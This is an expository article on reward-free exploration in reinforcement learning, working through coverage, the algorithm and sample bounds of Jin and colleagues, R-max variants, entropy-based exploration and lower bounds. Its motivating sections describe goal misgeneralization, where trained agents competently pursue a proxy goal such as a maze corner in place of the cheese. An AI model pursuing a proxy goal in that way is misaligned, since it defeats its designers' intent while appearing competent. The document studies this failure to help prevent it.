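# Reward-free exploration and the state coverage needed to tell rewards apart

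## Rewards, policies and what it means to cover an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward. Usually the designer fixes the reward first, and the agent explores to find out how to earn it. In reward-free exploration, the agent explores without a reward, and someone later specifies one and asks for a good way of earning it.

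*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) sets out the problem in this form. Its motive was that engineers often adjust a reward many times before an agent behaves as they want, and gathering fresh data each time is wasteful. The problem also bears on AI safety. An agent that trains on one reward can end up acting as if it pursued another, because the two rewards were equal in every situation it met. Data from more of the environment might have included situations where they differed.

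### The model of an environment

The standard model here is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The environment draws a starting state for each episode. At step h, the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current step, state and action. A reward function $r_h(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action at each step. Jin and colleagues assume this number is between 0 and 1.

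For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, some of them walls. The mouse can try to move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting the cheese, and the episode ends when it collects the cheese or after 128 steps. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the mazes.

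For a single fixed maze, the state is just the mouse's square, so S is at most 169. An algorithm can then keep a separate record for each state, and nothing it learns about one state carries over to another. This is called the tabular setting. If the maze changes between episodes, the state must also include the walls and the position of the cheese. The grid allows about 7 × 10^50 arrangements of walls, so no table could hold a record for every state.

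A policy gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$ at each step $h$. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. A mouse that reaches the cheese on move $d$ therefore gets a return of $\gamma^{d-1}$, so the return is higher for shorter routes. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Without discounting, the mouse's expected return is its chance of finding the cheese in time, and a 0.05-optimal policy brings that chance within five percentage points of the best possible.

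### Return as occupancy times reward

It helps to separate where a policy goes from what it earns there. The occupancy measure $q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. In the notation of *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the expected return is then

$$\sum_{h,s,a} q^\pi_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

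At step h the agent collects $r_h(s,a)$ with probability $q^\pi_h(s,a)$, so the average reward at that step is the sum of $q^\pi_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The average total reward is the sum of these averages over the H steps, which gives the formula.

Suppose the mouse stands at a junction, goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and then walks to the end of the passage it took. If there is a reward of 1 at the left end, the expected return is 0.7. If the reward is at the right end instead, the expected return is 0.3, even though the occupancies are the same.

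Transition probabilities constrain occupancies, because the probability of being in a state at one step must equal the probability that flows into it from the step before. This is why exploring without a reward can work. An agent with good estimates of the transitions can calculate the occupancy of any policy, multiply it by any reward, and look for the policy with the highest total without taking another step in the environment.

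### Two goals that pay the same

The designer of the maze wants the mouse to get the cheese, and the reward for collecting it expresses this true goal. A different reward gives 1 the first time the mouse enters the top-left corner, which requires one extra bit in the state to record whether the mouse has already been there. This second reward is a proxy goal because it favours similar behaviour to the first in most training situations but very different behaviour in some others.

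In a maze with the cheese in the corner, entering the corner and collecting the cheese are one event. Both rewards pay 1 on the same move, the episode ends there, and neither has paid anything before. The two returns are therefore equal for every policy, including clumsy ones. Discounting changes nothing, since it shrinks both by the same factor, and if walls seal off the corner both returns are zero. Writing $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward, the difference in expected return is

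$$\sum_{h,s,a} q^\pi_h(s,a)\,\bigl(r_h(s,a)-\tilde r_h(s,a)\bigr),$$

and the bracket is zero everywhere the mouse can go. It can practise in a million such mazes, with new walls and a new starting square each time, and still have no evidence about which reward the designer meant.

When the cheese is not in the corner, the proxy and true goals give different returns. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 on the proxy goal and 0 on the true goal. If it runs into the cheese on the way, the episode ends, and it earns 1 on the true goal and 0 on the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each setting of the maze a level, and a level is distinguishing, roughly, if a policy can score perfectly on the proxy goal but poorly on the true one. If one training episode in a thousand uses a distinguishing level, a mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner loses at most 0.001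 of expected return, which training is rarely precise enough to correct.

The resulting failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from an ordinary failure of capability, in which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization the agent stays competent but acts as if it pursued a proxy goal. In one experiment, mouse agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner ran to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The words "as if" are needed because the term describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues grant that more than one objective may fit what an agent does, and they required only that a plausible proxy fit.

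### What coverage measures

Data cannot distinguish two rewards that differ only at state-action pairs the data never include. Coverage describes how well the data reach those pairs. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode of data collection includes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one such visit takes roughly $1/\mu_h(s,a)$ episodes. At a probability of 0.001, collecting fifty samples of that action takes about 50,000 episodes. The total length of data collection is determined by the pair that takes longest to reach its required number of samples.

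Raw counts are a harsh standard, though, because some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does. Jin and colleagues compare the data with the best that any policy could manage:

$$\max_\pi \frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

A value of 10 means that some policy would visit the pair ten times as often as it appears in the data. Coverage is good when this ratio is moderate for every action in every state that some policy has a real chance of reaching. States that no policy has a real chance of reaching are exempt because they can add almost nothing to any policy's return.

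Average coverage can look good even when one state-action pair is almost never visited. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) defines a family of coverage objectives in which a single parameter shifts the emphasis from the average pair to the worst one. Suppose there are 100 equally important pairs, so each should get a hundredth of the visits, but one gets a ten-thousandth and the other 99 share the rest equally. The ratio of target share to actual share is 100 for the neglected pair and about 0.99 for the others. The average ratio is only about 2, compared with 1 for perfectly even data. The worst case matters for reward-free exploration because the reward is chosen later and may be placed on the neglected pair.

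### Why reward-led data leave gaps

An agent that trains on a reward soon spends most of its time where that reward has led it. Once the mouse has found a short path to the corner, it follows that path in nearly every episode, so ten thousand more episodes add little new data. Designers commonly add some randomness. In ε-greedy exploration (this ε is unrelated to the accuracy ε above), the agent takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the one it currently rates best. If that probability is 0.1 and there are four moves to choose from, the mouse takes a particular move that it rates poorly one time in forty, and the chance of ten such moves in a row is about 10^−16.

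*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an agent that never explores. The agent starts in the top-left cell of an N by N grid, and every move takes it one row down and one column left or right. A chest in the bottom-right cell holds either a treasure with reward 1 or a bomb with reward −1, with equal odds. Each step towards the chest has a reward of −0.01/N. The chest's expected reward is zero, so the expected total for the trip is slightly negative. An agent that only maximizes expected reward on present knowledge therefore stays away and never learns what the chest contains. Its data may be adequate for the policy it follows, but they are useless to anyone who later wants to know about the chest.

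In the cheese example, coverage has a further limit that no policy can remove, because the training set-up determines the maze. If one maze in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, the mouse cannot encounter those situations in more than one episode in a thousand, however it moves. Increasing that kind of coverage requires changing how the levels are chosen.

### Why random movement is no substitute

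An obvious remedy is to ignore rewards and move at random, which works fairly well in a plain maze. Jonasson and Schramm (2000), in *On the cover time of planar graphs*, proved that a random walk on a connected planar graph of n points visits every point in fewer than 6n² steps on average. A planar graph is a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, as a flat maze can. For 169 squares the bound is about 171,000 steps, or up to four times that for a mouse that wastes moves bumping into walls. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, reach a similarly favourable conclusion about learning by random exploration in common grid worlds, where every move has another that undoes it.

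Random exploration becomes very slow when a mistake erases all the agent's progress. Liu and Brunskill's contrasting example is a chain of n + 1 states in which one action moves the agent a step to the right and the other returns it to the start. An agent acting at random reaches the far end only after n correct choices in a row, and the expected time grows like 2^n. For n = 20 that is about two million steps, while an agent that knows the way needs 20. They see the same structure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where death returns the player to the start and agents relying on random perturbation have done badly.

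Short episodes have the same effect as traps. In Osband and colleagues' grid, a random policy reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N per episode, so for N = 50 it takes about 10^15 episodes on average. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise, and moves right whenever it knows how, needs at most 50 episodes. A short time limit has the same effect in the mouse's maze. Crossing an empty 13 by 13 grid from corner to corner takes at least 24 moves. If the episode lasted exactly 24 moves, a random mouse would succeed about once in a hundred million tries, but with unlimited time it would get there without much difficulty.

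Textbooks present the general case as a combination lock, in which only one action at each step keeps the agent on course. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) contains a version with A actions where the agent must choose correctly for the first H/2 steps, which random play does with probability at most $A^{-H/2}$. With four actions and H = 40, random play would need about a trillion episodes to succeed. The ε-greedy method does not help, because every value estimate stays at zero until the first success, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) concludes that an algorithm which does not adapt its exploration to what it has learned must guess the whole sequence at once.

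So an agent that has to be ready for any reward must deliberately seek out neglected states, which raises three questions. How many episodes does it take to explore well enough for every reward at once? Would data of that quality expose every proxy, or could a mouse that seeks the corner still go undetected? And how close does the training of real systems, including large AI models, come to this coverage?

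## How an agent can explore well enough for any later reward

An agent can prepare for any reward by practising how to reach each state, since a reward can only matter in states the agent can reach. Jin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, proved that the data it collects are good enough for every reward at once, and bounded the number of episodes it needs.

### The two phases

In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes. Before each one, it picks a policy based on everything it has seen so far. It observes states but receives no reward, and it collects a dataset of states, actions and next states. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy for it from this dataset, without acting in the environment again. A method is better if it needs fewer episodes.

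With probability at least 1 − p, exploration produces a dataset that works for all reward functions simultaneously. The guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary reads the dataset, puts the reward where the data are thinnest, and keeps choosing new rewards after seeing each resulting policy. A separate guarantee for each reward would be much weaker. If each of a thousand rewards had a 1% chance of failure, ten would fail on average, and an adversary could search for them.

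The guarantee is also useful to a designer who expects to change the reward often. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of results of this kind, compares the number of episodes needed. Learning afresh for each of k rewards takes on the order of $k \cdot SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while reward-free exploration takes on the order of $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of H, however large k is. If the powers of H are equal, reward-free exploration needs about S times as many episodes for a single reward, so it becomes more efficient once the designer expects to try more than about S rewards.

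### States too rare to matter

No algorithm can learn accurate transition probabilities for every state, because some states are almost or entirely unreachable. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with five states. The agent starts in $s_0$, and its first move may take it to one of the others, where it stays whatever it does. It can easily reach $s_1$ and $s_3$, but no action leads to $s_4$. The action most likely to reach $s_2$ does so with probability one in a million, so the agent would need a million episodes on average to see $s_2$ once.

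$s_2$ is also unimportant because it is so rarely reached. Even if the agent received the maximum reward of 1 at every remaining step after reaching $s_2$, this would add at most $H/10^6$ to any policy's expected return.

To make this precise, let $\lambda_h(s)$ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches state s at step h. The state is δ-significant at that step if

$$\lambda_h(s) \ge \delta.$$

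With δ = 10^−5, the states $s_2$ and $s_4$ are insignificant, while $s_1$ and $s_3$ are significant. The definition applies to a state at a particular step. The mouse needs 24 moves to cross an empty maze from corner to corner, so the far corner is insignificant at each of the first 24 steps and can become significant later.

This exemption depends on the cap on rewards. If a later reward function could assign a loss of a million to $s_2$, the agent could not safely ignore that state. A designer worried about rare disasters would have to lower δ in proportion to the possible loss, and exploration would take correspondingly longer.

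### An artificial reward for each state and step

Because the environment supplies no reward, the algorithm defines its own. For each state s and step h, the reward is 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The agent can compute this reward just by observing which state it is in. A policy's expected return then equals its probability of being in s at step h, so the best policy is the one most likely to be there at that step, and its return is $\lambda_h(s)$.

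The whole procedure has six steps.

1. For each of the SH combinations of state and step, which serve as targets, run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for $N_0$ episodes on that target's reward. Keep all $N_0$ policies that it used along the way.
2. Alter each of these policies at its own target, so that on arrival the agent picks one of the A actions uniformly at random.
3. Put the policies for all targets into one pool.
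4. Draw a policy from the pool at random, play one episode with it and record what happens. Do this N times.
5. For each state, action and step in the recorded episodes, estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed.
6. When a reward arrives, compute a good policy for the estimated model with that reward.

The agent must choose its action at random when it reaches the target because the target's reward gives it no reason to try more than one action there, and a later reward may depend on any of them. The dataset excludes the practice episodes from the learning stage because the proof requires independent draws from a single distribution μ, and during practice the agent keeps changing its policy in response to what it has seen.

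This replaces one problem with SH problems, each with a reward for a single state at a single step. Such a reward is as sparse as a reward can be, so the learning algorithm cannot rely on random moves to find it. Jin and colleagues use EULER, an algorithm based on optimism under uncertainty from *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019). For every action, EULER computes an optimistic value, which is the current estimate plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. It then follows the policy with the highest optimistic value. An action the agent has hardly tried keeps a large bonus, so the agent seeks it out. If repeated tries yield little reward, the bonus eventually becomes too small to make up for the low estimate, and the agent chooses other actions.

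### Why every significant state gets its share of the data

Other algorithms with a performance guarantee could fill the same role, but EULER makes smaller errors when the best achievable return is small. The best return for a target is $\lambda_h(s)$, which may be tiny. Write $q^\pi_h(s)$ for the probability that policy π is in s at step h. Jin and colleagues adapt Zanette and Brunskill's analysis to show that, with high probability, the $N_0$ policies for a target satisfy

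$$\lambda_h(s) - \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{\pi} q^\pi_h(s) \;\le\; c\left(\sqrt{\frac{SAH\,\lambda_h(s)\,\iota}{N_0}} + \frac{S^2AH^4\iota^3}{N_0}\right),$$

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The left side is the average shortfall: how much less often the learned policies reach the target than the best policy would.

A shortfall of half of $\lambda_h(s)$ is good enough. Up to logarithmic factors, a number of episodes $N_0$ proportional to $S^2AH^4/\delta$ achieves this for every δ-significant target. Without the $\lambda_h(s)$ under the square root, $N_0$ would have to grow like $1/\delta^2$. Since δ will turn out to be proportional to ε/S, the leading term in the total number of episodes would then contain $S^4/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $S^2/\varepsilon^2$.

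The coverage guarantee now takes only multiplication. On average, the policies for a target reach it with probability at least $\lambda_h(s)/2$. On arrival they take any given action with probability 1/A. When the agent draws from the pool, it gets a policy for this target with probability 1/(SH). Policies for other targets may also pass through the state, which can only help. The probability that an episode of data includes action a in state s at step h is therefore at least

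$$\mu_h(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_h(s)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{A}\cdot\frac{1}{SH}.$$

No policy can visit the pair with a probability above $\lambda_h(s)$, so for every significant state and every action,

$$\max_\pi \frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH.$$

This limit is the same for states that are easy or hard to reach. A state that the best policy reaches in one episode in a thousand appears in the data far less often than a state it always reaches, but each appears at a comparable fraction of its own best possible rate.

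### From the data to a policy for any reward

The planner treats the estimated transitions $\hat P$ as if they were the real ones. The simplest planner is value iteration, which starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state, it adds an action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state and keeps the action with the highest total. This finds the exact best policy for the estimated model. Jin and colleagues also prove that natural policy gradient works, which starts from uniformly random actions and repeatedly raises the probability of those with higher estimated value. It takes computation but no further episodes.

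A good policy in the model is good in the environment if the two agree about what policies are worth. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected return of π in the environment for the given reward and $\hat V^\pi$ its expected return in the model. The central lemma states that, with high probability, $|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi| \le \varepsilon$ for every policy and every reward function. Its proof starts from an identity for the difference:

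$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat P_h(s' \mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(s' \mid s_h,a_h)\bigr)\,\hat V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\right].$$

Here $\hat V^\pi_{h+1}(s')$ is the return that the model predicts from state s′ onwards, and the expectation is over episodes in the real environment. Each term is the error from using the model's transition instead of the real one for a single step, so errors in states that π rarely visits add little to the sum. The proof bounds the errors separately for insignificant and significant states.

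In an insignificant state the model may be completely wrong, but the damage per visit is at most H, because predicted returns lie between 0 and H. At any given step a policy is in each such state with probability below δ, and there are at most S of them. The error is therefore at most HSδ per step and $H^2S\delta$ over the episode. Jin and colleagues choose

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2SH^2},$$

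which makes this total at most ε/2.

For significant states, the proof first measures the error on the distribution the data came from. After N recorded episodes, the average squared error in the predicted value of the next state is of order $H^2S/N$, up to logarithms. Policy π may visit these states more often than the data did, but by a factor of at most 2SAH, so its average squared error is at most of order $2SAH \cdot H^2S/N$. Taking the square root and adding up H steps gives an error of order

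$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5S^2A}{N}}.$$

This is at most ε/2 if N is a large enough multiple of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithms.

One of the two factors of S in this result comes from the coverage ratio, because the pool has to divide its episodes among all the states. The other arises because the data must work for every reward. The predicted values $\hat V^\pi_{h+1}$ depend on a reward that nobody has chosen yet, so the error bound has to hold at once for every way of assigning values between 0 and H to the S states. The number of such assignments, counted to a fixed precision, is exponential in S, and the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to S.

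It remains to compare the planner's policy $\hat\pi$ with the best policy $\pi^*$. Their difference in the real environment splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi} = \bigl(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\bigr)+\bigl(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\bigr)+\bigl(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\bigr).$$

The outer brackets each compare the model with the environment for one policy, so the lemma bounds each by ε. The middle bracket compares two policies inside the model, and it is at most ε because the planner's policy is within ε of the best one there. The total is at most 3ε, or 2ε if the planner is exact. The lemma has to cover all policies because $\hat\pi$ depends on the data, and a planner tends to pick a policy whose value the model overestimates.

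To finish within ε, the agent runs the procedure with a third of the intended ε, which changes only the constants. Including the practice episodes, the number of episodes is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7}{\varepsilon},$$

times logarithmic factors. The term with $\varepsilon^2$ is the cost of recording data, and the other is the cost of learning the pool. The failure probability p enters only through the logarithms, so making failure a hundred times less likely costs little.

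### What the numbers look like

In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, running the procedure with ε = 0.2 gives a threshold of δ = 0.2/(2 × 100 × 400), or 2.5 in a million. The agent may therefore ignore any state that the best policy would reach less than once in 400,000 episodes. If all 100 states were that rare at every step, they would contribute at most 100 × 0.0000025 × 20 × 20 = 0.1 to the error, which is half of ε. The planning argument multiplies ε by 3, so the final policy is within 0.6 of the best possible return, on a scale that runs up to 20.

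The coverage ratio is at most 2 × 100 × 4 × 20 = 16,000, which is enough, even though it looks poor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula for recorded data gives about 3.2 × 10^12 episodes. That much data includes at least 200 million samples of each action from a state that some policy can always reach, and about 500 from a state right at the threshold.

Learning the pool takes far more episodes, about 2.6 × 10^18 for the same numbers, or 800,000 times as many as recording. This is because the agent practises separately for each of its 2,000 targets, each time for long enough to learn how to reach a state that is only just significant. Recording takes more episodes than learning the pool only when ε falls below $1/(S^2H^2)$, which here is one in four million. Jin and colleagues' description of their algorithm as near-optimal refers to its behaviour as ε becomes very small with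 S, A and H fixed. At any accuracy that a designer would plausibly ask for in this example, the largest term in the bound is the one for learning the pool, which that description leaves out.

Learning one target at a time also worsens the other term. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this as the reason the bound is loose in H. Later algorithms don't use separate targets. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) choose each episode to directly shrink an upper bound on the model's error. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) replace the separate runs with a single one.

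### R-max without rewards

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), an older algorithm for deliberate exploration, needs only a small change to work without rewards. The agent starts with an optimistic model, in which every action it has not yet tried often enough in a state gives the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where that reward continues. The agent always follows the policy that is best in this model. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it marks the pair as known and replaces the optimistic entry with what it has observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent's policy is always either close to optimal or likely to produce new information, so the agent never has to decide whether to explore.

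With an ordinary reward, an R-max agent may stop exploring once it has found a good enough source of reward. Jin and colleagues prevent this with a method they call ZeroRMax, which sets the reward to 0 in all known states and 1 in unknown states. The agent can then get reward in the model only by leaving the known states.

The analysis depends on the probability that an episode escapes the known states. If a state counts as known after m tries of each action, then with S states and A actions the agent can make at most about mSA useful visits before every state is known. With high probability, therefore, at most about mSA/x episodes have an escape probability above x, up to a logarithmic factor. In any other episode, even the policy most likely to leave the known states rarely does so. No policy can then gain much from the unknown states, and the model from that episode is good enough for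 planning.

For a final error of ε, Jin and colleagues need m of order $SH^8/\varepsilon^2$ and x of order $\varepsilon/H^3$, so mSA/x is of order $H^{11}S^2A/\varepsilon^3$. ZeroRMax must try every pair the same large number of times before counting it as known, and near the end of exploration each new try may take $1/x$ episodes. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues instead samples each state in proportion to how reachable it is, which avoids the extra factor of 1/ε.

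ZeroRMax also needs many episodes to be reliable. The agent does not know which episodes had a low escape probability, so it picks one at random and plans with the model from that episode. For it to be wrong with probability at most p, the episodes without a low escape probability must make up at most a fraction p of the total, which multiplies the bound by 1/p.

In the example with 100 states, and with p = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^22 episodes, some 4,000 times as many as the pool method. Both figures are numbers of episodes that suffice, and nobody has shown that ZeroRMax really needs so many. The ranking also depends on the number of states, because the ZeroRMax bound grows with $S^2$ while the bound for learning the pool grows with $S^4$. With the other numbers unchanged, ZeroRMax has the smaller bound once there are more than about 6,300 states. The advantage of the pool method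 is clear only when ε is small relative to the number of states.

### Maximum-entropy exploration

Another approach is to look for one way of behaving that spreads the agent's visits as evenly as the environment allows. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, measure evenness by entropy. If $d(s)$ is the long-run share of visits that go to state s, with later steps discounted, the entropy is

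$$-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s),$$

which is largest when all shares are equal. Their algorithm keeps a mixture of policies and draws one of them at the start of each episode. It estimates where the current mixture goes, sets a reward for each state that is higher the less often the mixture visits it, learns a policy for that reward, and adds the new policy to the mixture with a small weight. After enough rounds, the mixture's entropy comes close to the maximum.

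However, entropy can be close to its maximum even when an agent never visits one of the states. With 100 states and perfectly even visits, entropy is log 100, or about 4.605. If the agent misses one state and divides its time equally among the rest, entropy is log 99, or about 4.595, which is only 0.01 lower.

Another drawback of state entropy is that it doesn't account for actions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, give an example with five states in a row and two actions, one that moves the agent to the next state and one that returns it to the start. The policy with the highest state entropy always takes the same action in a given state. In one of the middle states it never takes the action that returns to the start, so the planner would have no data on that action if a later reward depended on it.

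*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an even smaller example. From the starting state, the agent chooses TEST or RANDOM and moves to one of two end states, where it stays. RANDOM leads to either with equal probability. TEST always leads to the same one, but which one depends on which of two possible worlds the agent is in. To maximize entropy, the agent must choose RANDOM every time, since TEST would make its visits uneven. It then never learns which world it is in, however many episodes it runs, although it could find out by choosing TEST once. If someone later rewards one of the end states, the agent has to guess whether TEST leads there. The pool method avoids this failure because it tries every action at each target, including the starting state.

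A change of objective repairs much of this. Hazan and colleagues mention a variant that maximizes the average of $\log d(s)$ over all states, and expect it to enforce more even coverage. The logarithm of a share goes to minus infinity as the share goes to zero, so leaving out a reachable state is no longer cheap. Ridel and Cohen show how strong this kind of objective is when it includes actions and steps. Suppose the agent can reach every pair at every step, and let $q^*$ be the occupancy measure that maximizes the sum of $\log q_h(s,a)$. At the maximum, shifting slightly towards any other policy π cannot increase the sum. The derivative of $\log q$ is 1/q, so this condition reads

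$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)-q^*_h(s,a)}{q^*_h(s,a)}\le 0, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \sum_{h,s,a}\frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)}{q^*_h(s,a)}\le SAH.$$

The ratios sum to at most SAH, so no single ratio can exceed SAH. One policy can therefore provide better coverage than the whole pool guarantees, but that policy is hard to find without knowing the transitions.

A search can only come close to the maximum, and Jin and colleagues calculate how close it has to come in the version that averages over states. If some policy visits a state more than 4S times as often as the mixture does, adding that policy to the mixture with a weight of about 1/S would raise the average logarithm by an amount of order 1/S. A mixture that falls short of the maximum by less than this amount cannot have such a gap, but a less accurate one might. According to Jin and colleagues, Hazan and colleagues' method needs on the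 order of $S^2A/x^3$ episodes to reach accuracy x, times a factor for the length of the horizon. Setting x = 1/S turns $S^2A/x^3$ into $S^5A$.

Jin and colleagues point out that this many episodes would suffice and that a sharper analysis might give a lower number. Their figure could also be too low, because Hazan and colleagues' own bound for ordinary entropy includes another term, of order $S^3/x^6$, which would grow like $S^9$ at the same accuracy.

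Zhang and colleagues look for a compromise between entropy and the sum of logarithms. They use Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a parameter α, and apply it to pairs of states and actions:

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^\alpha.$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy, and smaller values penalize neglected pairs more heavily. In the five-state example, the best policy for α = 0.5 collects all ten pairs in 44 transitions on average. They also prove that data from policies that maximize this measure at each step are enough to plan for any reward. For α near 0, this takes on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same order as the recording phase of Jin and colleagues' method. At α = 0.5 the number is on the order of $H^7S^3A^2/\varepsilon^3$, and as α approaches 1 the bound becomes infinite. These figures exclude the episodes needed to find the maximizing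 policies.

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) later showed, in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, that maximizing ordinary entropy takes far fewer samples, with a leading term of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, where ε is now the error in the entropy. This grows with S, while the number of samples needed for reward-free exploration grows with $S^2$, and they conclude that maximizing entropy is a strictly easier statistical problem. An agent can therefore come close to the maximum entropy with too little data to plan for every reward.

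## How many episodes exploration without a reward must take

The upper bounds described so far give a number of episodes that is enough. A lower bound gives the minimum number that any algorithm needs in the hardest environments of a given size. For reward-free exploration, the two now agree up to constants and logarithms, at the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Learning for a single known reward takes on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so preparing for every reward takes about $S$ times as many.

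### One state with many possible successors

Jin and colleagues start their lower bound with a very small environment. The agent begins in a single state, takes one of A actions, moves to one of 2n end states and stays there. Each action slightly favours half the end states, leading to each of them with probability (1 + ε)/2n and to each of the others with probability (1 − ε)/2n. The agent does not know which half each action favours. With 100 end states and ε = 0.2, the two probabilities are 1.2% and 0.8%.

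If the agent knows the reward, the number of end states hardly matters. It can try each action repeatedly, average the rewards it would earn, and choose the action with the highest average. After m tries of an action, its average has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each action are enough, or 25 in the example.

Now suppose the reward is set after exploration, and is 1 on some fifty end states and 0 on the rest. An action is worth 0.6 if it favours those fifty, and about 0.5 if the fifty it favours are unrelated to them. The best action therefore depends on which end states each action favours. Since whoever sets the reward can pick any fifty, the agent must learn the favoured half of every action to be safe.

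The proof makes this precise by showing how to read the favoured halves off the agent's policies. For each action, Jin and colleagues draw up a list of candidate halves, chosen so that any two candidates agree on only about half of the end states. Such a list can be very long, since its possible length grows exponentially with n. To test a candidate for action a, they use the reward

$$\nu(s) = \frac12 + \frac{v(s)}{3} + \frac{v'(s)}{6}.$$

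Here v(s) is +1 if s is in the candidate half and −1 otherwise, and v′ is defined the same way for a candidate half of a second action. The rewards are therefore 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

If the candidate for action a is right, that action earns about 1/2 + ε/3, while every other action earns at most about 1/2 + ε/6. If the candidate is wrong, action a earns only about 1/2, and the second action beats it by about ε/6 when v′ is that action's true half. These numbers are approximate because the candidates overlap a little, but the gap stays above ε/12. A policy within ε/24 of the best must therefore choose action a more than half the time in the first case, and at most half the time for at least one v′ in the second. Anyone who can ask the agent for policies can therefore recover the favoured half of every action by testing each candidate on the list.

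The agent's data must therefore contain enough information to pick one candidate from the list. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this requires information proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, which is itself proportional to n. Each try of an action supplies at most ε² units of information, because the favoured end states are only slightly more likely than the others. So each action needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$ tries, and all the actions together need about $nA/\varepsilon^2$.

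The second factor of S arises because one state has transitions into many others, and a later reward can make any combination of them matter. Jin and colleagues point out that in most earlier lower bounds, S appears because the agent must learn the transitions out of many states.

### Many such states under a tree

To get the other factor of S, Jin and colleagues place n copies of this problem at the bottom of a binary tree. Action 1 moves the agent left and every other action moves it right, so the agent can steer to any of the n leaves. The tree's transitions are known in advance. All leaves lead to the same 2n end states, but each leaf has its own unknown probabilities of reaching them under each action. The environment has at most 4n states, so n is proportional to S.

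Each reward also adds 1 at a particular leaf, on top of the rewards in the end states, to give the agent a reason to go there. This outweighs anything the agent could gain by going elsewhere, because the construction keeps all end-state probabilities so close to even that the choice of leaf and action changes the total from the end states by at most 1/4. A policy within 1/4 of the best must therefore visit the rewarded leaf at least half the time and choose a good action there.

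The reward can single out any leaf, so the agent has to solve all n problems. Each episode passes through only one leaf and provides no information about the others. The agent therefore needs n times $nA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is on the order of $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

Long episodes make the task harder still. The agent stays in its end state and collects that state's reward at every remaining step, so a slightly worse choice at the leaf costs it roughly H times as much. To keep the total error below ε, it needs the probabilities to a precision of about ε/H, which takes H² times as many samples. The result is a lower bound on the order of

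$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

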